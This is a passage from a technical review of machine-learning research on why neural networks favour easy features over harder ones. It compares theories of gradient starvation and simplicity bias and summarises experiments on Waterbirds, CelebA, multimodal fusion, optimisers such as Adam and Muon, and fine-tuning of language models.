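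Events early in training can also have lasting effects when neither source is stronger. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found such effects with stereo pairs and with several views of the same object. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that blurring the input early in training lowered the performance of defect detectors that use colour and depth images, and that longer training did not reverse the decline. These results suggest that changing the start of training should help. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) takes up this idea using the data model of Huang and colleagues, and adds a first training stage that sets the branches' state before they are trained together.

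### Two sounds in one scene

A network can neglect a second sound even when its task requires both sound and vision. *Whence the Voice?* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that locate the source of a sound in an image. Training uses no labels; it raises the similarity between a sound and parts of its own image and lowers the sound's similarity to other images. The test puts two images side by side and adds their soundtracks together, so a perfect map of the sound sources would mark one object in each half.

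The first stage of their system marked one object and mostly missed the other. With a required overlap of 0.3 between map and object, it scored 61.7% for the dominant source and 3.6% for the second. Hu and colleagues define the dominant source in this test as the one the map covers better, so some gap is inevitable. But a map that exactly covered two objects of equal size would have an overlap of 0.5 with each, enough for both to count.

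The competition here is between two sources, not between sound and vision. The image encoder was pretrained and frozen, so training could not have erased the second object's visual features. Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to simplicity bias, but the thresholds in their loss may be a more specific cause. The loss treats image regions with a similarity above about 0.65 as matches and those below about 0.4 as mismatches. If a source starts with a low similarity, training therefore pushes it in the wrong direction, rather than just weakly in the right one. In their theoretical analysis, they likewise find that the thresholds amplify a small initial imbalance until only one source is selected.

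A second stage, trained after the first has converged, can recover the second source. It uses the first stage's map to separate the dominant source's region from the rest of the image, and learns to locate both sources. The complete system scored 53.3% on the pairs of sources, compared with 41.8% when the researchers trained both stages at once.

### Vision-language models

Large models that handle text and images raise a different problem, because in much of their training the two modalities are not used to predict the same label. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) studies models that must generate images, interpret them and predict text with one set of weights. Getting better at predicting text does not reduce the error in a generated image, so gradient starvation would not cause one task to suppress the other. The tasks can still compete for capacity, like two targets that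 share one hidden unit in a linear network. The paper found that simple tasks in one modality helped the other, while complex tasks competed with it. Sharing the attention and normalisation layers helped, as did giving each modality its own feed-forward layers.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained vision-language models from scratch and calls competition between modalities "largely solvable". It attributes the drop in performance from adding vision partly to the difference between image captions and ordinary training text, and partly to the rigid way dense layers divide their capacity. Mixture-of-experts layers, which learn to send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, reduced the second problem.

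Shared layers can also cause interference that separate branches avoid. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the loss of a modality partly to units in the fusion layers that respond to features from both modalities and entangle them. Linear networks with enough hidden units have no such interference, so in the linear theory earlier sharing helps the slower modality and does not hurt it.

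*Tri-PvP* (2026) tests which modality models that accept images, audio and text follow when the inputs conflict. Linear probes detected a bias towards images very reliably in the hidden layers of two models, but detected a bias towards audio less reliably. The probes came close to their final accuracy within the first few layers of Qwen2.5, while in Gemma4 they improved up to the middle and late layers. These results describe what trained models rely on. Showing that one modality suppressed another during training would also require a comparison with models trained without the favoured modality, as Du and colleagues made for audio and video.

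## What each theory means by an easy feature

Every explanation of suppression requires one feature to be easier than the other, but they define "easier" differently. In the 2018 model of gradient starvation, the easy feature is the more frequent one. In the 2021 theory and in deep linear networks, it is the one with the stronger signal. In work on nonlinear features, it is the one that requires fewer pieces in a decision boundary, fewer bits in a parity or fewer hidden units. In the account of memorisation in Waterbirds and CelebA, it is the less noisy one. Many experiments do not separate these definitions. The colour of a digit, for instance, meets all of them because it is present in every image, has a strong signal, is linear and has almost no noise.

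### Measures that do not need a trained network

If "easy" means "learned first", the claim that networks learn easy features first is true by definition and explains nothing. A useful measure of ease must be defined independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Most of the measures meet this requirement, at least in principle.

| Measure | What it requires | Available before training? |
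|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A record of which examples contain the feature | Yes |
| Singular value, deep linear networks | Inputs and targets | Yes |
| Singular value, 2021 theory | The data and the network's initial weights | Yes |
| Number of linear pieces | The rule linking feature to label | Yes, for a known rule |
| Degree of a Boolean function | The rule linking feature to label | Yes, for a known rule |
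| Noise level | The feature's value in every example | Yes, for a fixed representation |
| Number of hidden units | The rule and the architecture | Yes, for simple rules |
| Decodability | The untrained network | Yes |
| Description length | Learning curves for each feature on its own | No |
| Availability | An experimenter who sets it | Only in synthetic data |

Some of these definitions are hard to apply to photographs. Shah and colleagues can count the linear pieces of a slab exactly, but nobody can write down the boundary that separates photographs of cars from photographs of trucks, so the photograph in their joined images is complex only by analogy with the slabs. Polynomial degree can be a poor measure of difficulty even when it is known exactly, as it was for staircase functions.

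Morwani and colleagues instead define simplicity bias as the trained network's dependence on only a few directions of the input. This definition describes the outcome of training but does not rank features by difficulty, since a linear coordinate and a slab each occupy one direction.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues object that the "strength" in the 2021 theory mixes up how well a feature predicts the label (predictivity) with how readily a network can extract it (availability). They built datasets in which they could set the two separately. Each example has two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, drawn from bell curves whose centres depend on the class. The overlap between the curves sets each feature's predictivity. The network sees only a vector of 100 numbers,

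x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions, and the scale factors α_s and α_c set availability.

The best classifier for these data uses both features, so some reliance on the shortcut is justified. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the optimal linear classifier did. They kept the core feature's predictivity at 90%. When the shortcut was equally predictive but had a larger scale, networks with eight hidden layers over-relied on it. If its scale was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its scale was 64 times the core feature's, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear ones.

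The networks in this comparison minimised squared error on overlapping classes. The best linear predictor under squared error is the same however the features are scaled, so a linear network trained for long enough must end up unbiased on this task. By contrast, in a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on separable data, a feature three times as strong as another contributes nine times as much to the margin.

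The paper also gives a theorem that, among very wide two-layer networks in the linearised regime, linear networks are unbiased and ReLU networks are not. The test is how the shape of the learned function changes when one feature's scale changes. In the linear case the function has only one possible shape, so the shape never changes. But that function gives z₁ and z₂ weights proportional to a₁²μ₁ and a₂²μ₂, where a is a feature's scale and μ is the distance of its class centres from zero. With equal μ and scales of 3 and 1, the ratio is again 9 to 1, so a network can pass this test and still rely mostly on the stronger feature.

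Under the theorem, a ReLU network's function is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. A feature that is right 70% of the time overtakes one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is about 2.4 times as large. The product thus combines predictivity and availability, which the experiments separated, into something much like strength. The proof approximates the ReLU kernel by a quadratic, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the preference but no useful estimate of its size.

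The same manipulation works in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object's colour even when it was less predictive. In Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or turning the background grey each helped the network classify more birds correctly when the background was misleading. Calling the background "available" because a network over-relies on it is circular, but the prediction that a smaller or greyer background will have less influence could have turned out false.

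Availability is harder to separate from a feature's correlation with the label when researchers measure availability instead of setting it. Lim and colleagues computed an availability score for a shortcut and found that the score rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label. When a dataset contained two shortcuts, the score could also miss the one the network learned later.

### Description length

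Marty and colleagues put predictive power and complexity on one scale, in bits. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of N examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. They can first send a model and then only the corrections that the model leaves necessary. The expected total is

L + N × ℓ

where L is the length of the model's description and ℓ is the average number of bits still needed per label, which equals the model's cross-entropy loss. A learner that minimises this total switches from a simple feature to a complex one when the dataset reaches the size

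N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex)

For example, a shortcut that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.81 bits per label to encode, and a perfect core feature leaves none. If the core feature takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, the learner switches to it after about 2,500 examples. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time leaves only 0.29 bits per label, so the switch comes at about 7,000. If the shortcut is perfect, the core feature saves no bits and the learner never switches. This argument doesn't involve gradients, so it competes with gradient starvation as an explanation of why networks ignore a redundant feature.

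To test the formula, the team trained small fully connected networks to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. In one version, colour matched the label 75% of the time and shape always did. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In another version, 15% of the labels contradicted the shape, and colour indicated opposite labels in two equally common environments. A watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from 50 patterns per environment, identified the environment, so a network that memorised all 100 patterns could work out the label from the colour. The networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, but with more data they switched to the watermark and became less robust.

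Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. But the predictions themselves came from training networks. To find L for one feature, Marty and colleagues trained the same kind of network on growing datasets in which only that feature was informative, and added up the loss on new examples in excess of its final level:

L ≈ Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ_N)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i after training on the examples before it. A feature is "simple" if the network learns it from few examples. This definition is circular if used to explain why shape is harder than colour, but not if used to explain competition, because learning curves for each feature alone predict which one the network will choose when it has both. The theory also assumes that training has converged, so it cannot predict how long a network will take to learn the feature it eventually prefers.

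### The same feature in different architectures

Shah and colleagues found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on a linear coordinate rather than 5-slabs, and on a 5-slab rather than 7-slabs. Small input changes that caused errors in one network often caused errors in the others. The researchers conclude that the notion of simplicity is consistent across models, which seems true for the features they tested.

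It cannot be consistent for every architecture, and the measure that Zhang and colleagues use makes this explicit, because it counts whatever units the architecture has. Take a network whose hidden units each square a weighted sum of the inputs. Two such units compute the product of two inputs exactly:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Without bias terms, this network gives x and −x the same output, so it can't compute a linear feature, however many units it has. This reverses the usual order of difficulty, even though the data are the same.

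Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found a less extreme dependence in standard architectures. He trained fully connected networks and small transformers on parity features of d bits, half of which determine the label. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 updates, both learned features of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples and the same number of updates, the fully connected network learned features of up to 22 bits, while the transformer's accuracy on 16 bits fell from 100% to 73.6%. The transformer could no longer fit even its training data in 10,000 updates, so overfitting was not the cause. Increasing the updates in proportion to the data raised the transformer's limit to 20 bits at 240,000 examples.

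When the features were noisy, the transformers handled the noise better, and the fully connected networks handled long features better. Paren then combined five weak features, each correct 60% of the time, with one perfect feature. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training set but usually failed to use the perfect feature when it had ten or more bits. Both could learn a 16-bit feature from the same number of examples when nothing else was informative, so the weak features seem to have suppressed the perfect one, though the combined inputs were also longer, which may have contributed.

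The perfect feature did best when the weak ones had only two bits, although Qiu and colleagues had found that simpler shortcuts slowed learning of the core feature more. Shorter weak features also leave fewer irrelevant bits in the input, which may explain this result. When every batch contained new examples, the fully connected networks improved and the transformers often got worse.

Bit length ranked the features in roughly the same order for both architectures, but the architectures differed in how much extra predictive power a feature needed to make up for extra bits. A measure that ignores architecture can therefore rank features that differ only in complexity, but it cannot predict which feature a network will choose when one is simpler and the other more reliable. The comparison does not isolate architecture completely, because Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters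 and were trained with weight decay, dropout and a lower learning rate.

Results on natural images are similar. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured how well various models separated pairs of classes in CIFAR-100. The models' rankings of the pairs by difficulty were positively correlated but far from identical. The distance between the average images of two classes explained almost none of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.058), but this is a crude measure, and a better one computed from the data alone might explain more.

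Ease also depends on the optimiser. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), when a deep linear network is trained with a simplified version of the Muon optimiser, a mode's singular value no longer determines when the network learns it, so the strongest modes do not come first. The paper also reports that this optimiser removes linear attention's tendency to train one head at a time. Removing the order does not necessarily remove suppression, since Yunis found that networks trained with Muon still ignored the photograph in joined images.

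### Two cases where the measures disagree

Paren expects the various measures to be highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions. They would then predict equally well in practice, but this would not show which one is the cause, though constructed cases can separate them.

In the first case, a weak linear feature x₁ = 0.1y competes with a strong exclusive-or, where x₂ and x₃ are each ±1 and x₂x₃ = y. In the second, a linear feature present in only 10% of examples competes with a 5-slab that predicts every label.

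| Measure or theory | Weak linear feature or strong exclusive-or | Rare linear feature or frequent 5-slab |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | No preference | Slab |
| Singular value, deep linear networks | Linear | Linear |
| Number of linear pieces | Linear | Linear |
| Degree of a Boolean function | Linear | Does not apply |
| Number of hidden units | Linear | Linear |
| Noise level | No preference | Slab |
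| Largest normalised margin | Mostly exclusive-or | Slab |
| Description length | Depends on measured costs | Slab, given enough data |

In the first case, the margin depends on scale, but the measures that count pieces, bits or units do not. For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, a logit margin of 1 on every example requires weights with a squared length of 40 if the network uses only the linear feature, and 5.66 if it uses only the exclusive-or. Long training with cross-entropy should therefore favour the exclusive-or. Very small initial weights should also favour it, because the function G of Tsoy and Konstantinov, which determines where small hidden units turn first, is 0.05 along the linear feature and 0.35 near the exclusive-or. Both calculations favour the linear feature when its size exceeds about 0.82. Many irrelevant inputs could still tip the outcome towards the linear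 feature.

No experiment has settled this case. Hermann and colleagues varied scale and nonlinearity separately, giving both features the same scale when they passed the core feature through extra nonlinear layers. Shah and colleagues state that their theorem on slabs holds even when the linear feature has a much smaller margin in the input, but the theorem covers only a few steps of training with fixed outgoing weights. A direct test would shrink the linear feature without changing the nonlinear one, and check whether the network switches to relying more on the nonlinear feature.

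Experiments by Shah and colleagues give a partial answer to the second case. Their networks relied on a noisy linear coordinate even when it was informative on only half of the examples and every slab coordinate was informative on all of them. This is evidence against frequency being the deciding factor.

It does not refute the description-length account. When the linear coordinate is informative on half of the examples, using a slab saves half a bit per example. This saving covers the extra bits needed to describe the slab only if the dataset has at least twice as many examples as there are extra bits. Nobody has measured how many extra bits the slab needs, or tested a linear feature that is truly rare. A linear feature that was informative on only 10% of examples would leave nine tenths of the residual untouched, and on most examples the network could learn only from the slab.

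## Which assumptions hold in networks trained in practice

Most theorems about the suppression of harder features describe a network that starts from random weights and learns one labelled task by gradient descent in very small steps. Many also assume that the easy feature always predicts the correct label. Networks used in practice usually start from pretrained weights and are trained with an optimiser such as Adam, on data where the easy feature sometimes predicts the wrong label.

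### Shortcuts with exceptions

Several of the most severe predictions require an easy feature that predicts the label perfectly or almost perfectly. Morwani and colleagues' proof that nonlinear features are absent from the hidden layer requires a linear feature that separates the classes completely. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that exceptions to the easy feature become vanishingly rare. The slowdown factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) removes the core feature's gradient only when the easy feature is perfect (ρ = 1).

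Common benchmarks do not meet this condition. The background conflicts with the bird in 5% of the Waterbirds training images, and men make up 6% of the blond people in CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues' examples from ImageNet also seem to have exceptions. Most photographs labelled "butterfly" show flowers, and most labelled "tench", a fish, show someone holding it.

A shortcut can lower the residuals much more on some datasets than on others. On Waterbirds, a classifier that ignores the image and predicts each class's overall share has an average residual of 0.36. The best classifier that sees only the background has an average residual of 0.09, so about three quarters of the training signal disappears. On CelebA, using gender alone lowers the average residual only from 0.25 to 0.23, because most women in the dataset, like most men, have dark hair. Gradient starvation by gender can therefore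 explain little of what happens on CelebA, the dataset Pezeshki and colleagues used for their largest test.

These benchmarks cannot show how common perfect shortcuts are, because researchers build or choose datasets in which the shortcut fails on some test images. Without such images, they could not measure worst-group accuracy. A shortcut that held throughout one hospital's records might go unnoticed until the model was used at another hospital.

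Kirichenko and colleagues constructed a case of perfect correlation between background and label. They took a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on several versions of Waterbirds, and tested it on ordinary images and on birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Tested on ordinary backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
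| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Removing the last 5% of exceptions lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, about twice the drop from raising the shortcut's agreement with the label from 50% to 95%. The network trained without exceptions still recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the others did. The perfect shortcut therefore determined much of the output, but the network still learned features of the bird.

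The network in the last row never saw a natural background in training on this task, so it could not have learned the shortcut from that training. It still scored about as low on ordinary images as the network trained with 5% exceptions. Part of a poor worst-group score may therefore come from backgrounds that make images harder to classify, rather than from the shortcut.

### Unused features that the network has learned

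Some theories of feature neglect predict that when a network's output ignores a feature, its hidden layers lack that feature too. Last-layer retraining tests this on real images by replacing a trained network's final layer with a linear probe fitted to held-out images in which every group is equally common. The new layer can only reweight what the hidden layers already compute.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to six datasets of images and text. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training, and a new last layer raised it to 91.1%. Group DRO reached 90.6% alone and 90.0% with a new last layer. On all six datasets, methods designed to protect the worst group beat ordinary training by at most one or two percentage points once both had a new last layer. Most of the benefit of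 these methods therefore comes from weighting the features better rather than learning better ones.

Pretraining may have supplied many of these features, since every network in that comparison started from pretrained weights. This explanation is less complete for two of the datasets, satellite images and chest X-rays, which look little like the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks had to learn relevant features from the new data. But Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining strongly affected how well a new last layer worked, whereas strong regularisation made little difference on most datasets. Their best results, 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, came from a stronger pretrained network, ConvNeXt, with ordinary training and a new last layer.

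Results from random starting weights are less consistent. Kirichenko and colleagues could still recover the photograph from joined images with 1% or 5% exceptions. *The Rich and the Simple* repeated the test with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch. On ResNet-34, a new last layer reached 47.6% worst-group accuracy with 1% exceptions, no better than guessing, and 59.3% with 5%. Training with Adam instead raised these figures to 69.1% and 82.7%. Whether a network learns the neglected feature therefore depends on the details of training as well as the data.

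Kirichenko and colleagues also report that the logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the logits for its background alone and its bird alone. This supports, in a real though pretrained network, the assumption of such a split in the analysis behind the slowdown factor. The analysis also assumes that the shortcut's part of the logit has settled at its best value, which is more doubtful when training takes large steps.

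### Adam and small gradients

Gradient starvation requires an optimiser that takes small steps when gradients are small. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, often does not, because it divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. A weight whose gradient is small but steady therefore still changes by nearly the full learning rate at each step.

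Without its running averages, Adam becomes sign descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount at each step and the gradient determines only the direction. In a linear classifier with x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1y, both weights therefore grow equally. When the margin reaches 5, x₂ contributes 0.45 to it, compared with 0.05 under gradient descent. x₂ would also contribute 0.45 after the same number of steps if x₁ were absent, so x₁ no longer suppresses x₂, although x₂ is still weak.

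That result depends on each feature having its own input coordinate. Suppose the classifier instead receives (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which contain the same information. Gradient descent gives the same result as before, but sign descent weights the two coordinates equally, so x₂ cancels out. This may be one reason Shah and colleagues, who rotated their slab data, found suppression with every optimiser they tried.

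The theorems in *The Rich and the Simple* show another way Adam can help. They assume a loss that falls linearly with the margin, so every residual stays at 1 and no starvation can occur. As in the slab data, one class lies on both sides of the other along the second coordinate. Gradient descent eventually turns every hidden unit towards the first coordinate, whereas sign descent makes the units for the divided class weight both coordinates equally, however small the second coordinate's gradient is. In simulations on these data, Adam's curved boundary improved test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

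The same paper reports larger gains elsewhere:

| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph, 5% exceptions: ResNet-18 with a new last layer, worst group | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Digits with a coloured patch: accuracy after swapping the patch colours | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA, worst group | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
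| CivilComments, worst group | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |

The first two tasks used networks trained from scratch. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where the networks were pretrained, the differences were within the error bars. The two text tasks used a pretrained BERT model and showed large differences. On CivilComments, this may just be because SGD trained BERT badly, since average accuracy was 73.0% with SGD and 83.7% with Adam. That explanation is less convincing for MultiNLI, where the averages differed by less than two points.

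### Larger steps

Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate and usually trained until the network fitted every training example. They measured accuracy on test images in which the shortcut carried no information. On coloured digits with 2.5% exceptions, the accuracy of ResNet-18 ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% and was generally higher at higher learning rates. On digits joined to photographs, with ten classes and 10% exceptions, it ranged from 26.2% to 47.5%. On a version with 25% exceptions, the accuracy of a fully connected network stayed near 35% at every learning rate. For a pretrained transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

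Some of Adam's advantage over SGD in *The Rich and the Simple* may come from an unfavourable learning rate for SGD. On the joined images, SGD started at 0.001, the smallest value that Barsbey and colleagues tried with ResNet-18 on similar data.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident errors on the exceptions. Large steps cause these errors by making the logits grow quickly while the network still follows the shortcut. For a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, the best logit is 2.94, where the majority and the exceptions contribute equal and opposite gradients to the shortcut's weights. If the logit overshoots to 5, the exceptions supply 89% of the total residual, and the net gradient reverses and weakens the shortcut. But overshooting does not increase the gradient for a core feature that is always right, because that gradient is set by the average residual, which falls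 from 0.095 to 0.056.

The main evidence for this mechanism is a correlation. Networks did better when the exceptions' share of the loss peaked higher during training. Focal loss adds some support, because it also increases the exceptions' share of the gradient, and its best setting brought ResNet-18 to 91.8% on the coloured digits, about the same as a large learning rate. The mechanism cannot help against a perfect shortcut, because then there are no exceptions.

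Puli and colleagues suggested that large steps help by making margins more equal. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on coloured digits and on pairs of digits by comparing the average loss on the majority with the average loss on the exceptions. The two losses were closer after training with small steps, though only slightly on the coloured digits.

### Muon and equal speeds

Muon evens out the directions in each weight update by setting all the nonzero singular values to approximately 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* studies a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, in deep linear networks with small, aligned starting weights. Each of a mode's two weights then grows at a constant rate of 1, so after time t the network has learned an amount t² of every unfinished mode. A mode of strength s is therefore complete at time √s. Modes of strength 3 and 1 finish at times 1.73 and 1, so the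 weaker mode finishes first, whereas under gradient descent it would finish last.

Changing this order does not necessarily remove suppression, as Yunis found with Muon on the joined images. When x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y predict the same output, they form a single mode, so there are no unequal singular values to correct, and x₁ still contributes nine times as much as x₂.

An experiment in the same paper added a pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that identified the digit, so either the pixel or the digit's shape was enough to predict the label. On test images where the two disagreed, the network trained with SGD ended up following the shape more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Probes could read both features from the last hidden layer throughout training, so the choice of optimiser changed how much each feature influenced the output,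 not whether the network represented it.

SGD was better than Muon at recognising digits without the pixel when the pixel had been faint in training, and Muon was better when it had been bright. The pattern was similar on conflicting images after training with the pixel missing from 5% or 10% of the images. These comparisons use each network's best accuracy at any point in training, which a developer could not identify without such test images.

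Adam also did worse than SGD in this setting, contrary to the conclusion of *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam makes networks more robust to shortcuts. Signal strength may explain the difference. A digit covers many pixels, so it can be a stronger signal than one faint pixel even though it is harder to classify. SGD would then favour the digit, which is the core feature, while Adam would help the shortcut by evening out the signals. The same evening out would help the core feature when the shortcut is the stronger signal. This explanation fits the effect of brightness, but the two papers also used different networks and stopping rules.

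### Pretrained language models

Language models learn from large amounts of text before fine-tuning, so they may already represent a feature that a small labelled dataset would suppress. Izmailov and colleagues' results for BERT support this. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, as on the image datasets, training a new last layer removed most of the difference between ordinary training and methods that protect the worst group. But BERT is much smaller than current language models, and both tasks are ordinary classification.

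Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, study more recent models. Their theory covers linear attention trained on a regression task in which a separate head learns each feature. They compare gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient after moving the weights a small step in the direction that increases the loss. They prove that, early in training, SAM makes the learning times of strong and weak features more similar than gradient descent does.

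The theorem gives only the direction of this effect, and the effect can be tiny. Suppose two features have strengths of 2 and 1, the weights start at 0.01, and a feature counts as learned at half its final size. By the theorem's formulas, the weaker feature then takes between 4.00 and 4.02 times as long to learn as the stronger one under either method. In simulations, however, SAM made the successive drops in the loss more even.

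SAM takes a lot of compute for large models, so Gangavarapu and colleagues changed the training data instead. They briefly trained a small language model, Pythia-70M, on 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions and recorded each example's loss at five points. They grouped the examples by these losses and duplicated the harder group, about 38% of the data. They then fine-tuned four pretrained models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters. The method raised accuracy on mathematics tests by up to 18% in relative terms, and it helped with both Muon and AdamW, a variant of Adam.

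Duplicating the same number of random examples made little difference, and duplicating easy ones lowered accuracy. The gain therefore came from the choice of examples, not longer training. This is consistent with easy features holding back harder ones, but Gangavarapu and colleagues did not measure features inside the models. An example can have a high loss because it needs a suppressed feature, or because it is a difficult problem that teaches the model more. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the same model with and without an easy feature and compare how well it learns the harder one.

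### The assumptions and the evidence

| Assumption | Prediction that depends on it | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The easy feature never fails | The core gradient vanishes, or hard features are absent | Waterbirds has 5% exceptions; gender is a weak predictor in CelebA | Fails in these benchmarks; frequency elsewhere unknown |
| A feature the output ignores is missing from the hidden layers | Low worst-group accuracy means absence | A new last layer raises Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%, but ResNet-34 trained from scratch stays near chance on joined images | Fails in pretrained networks; can hold from scratch |
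| The shortcut and core features add separate parts to the logit | The slowdown factor | Background and bird logits nearly add up on Waterbirds | Holds approximately in one pretrained network |
| Neighbouring layers are balanced | Stronger signals grow first | Yunis found weak, temporary alignment in most of the networks tested | Mostly fails |
| Small gradients produce small steps | Gradient starvation | Adam rescales each weight's gradient | Fails for Adam; effect on shortcuts varies |
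| Steps are very small | The shortcut settles at its best logit | Accuracy on coloured digits ranges from 68.3% to 91.5% with the learning rate | Fails with large learning rates |
| Stronger modes grow faster | The order of learning in deep linear networks | Spectral gradient descent learns all modes at the same rate | Fails for simplified Muon |
| Training starts from random weights | The network must learn the core feature in competition with the shortcut | A pretrained network scores 94% on birds against grey after training with a perfect shortcut | Fails for most models in use |
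| Easy features suppress hard ones in language models | Repeating hard examples should help | Accuracy rises by up to 18%, without measurements of features | Not directly tested by this result |
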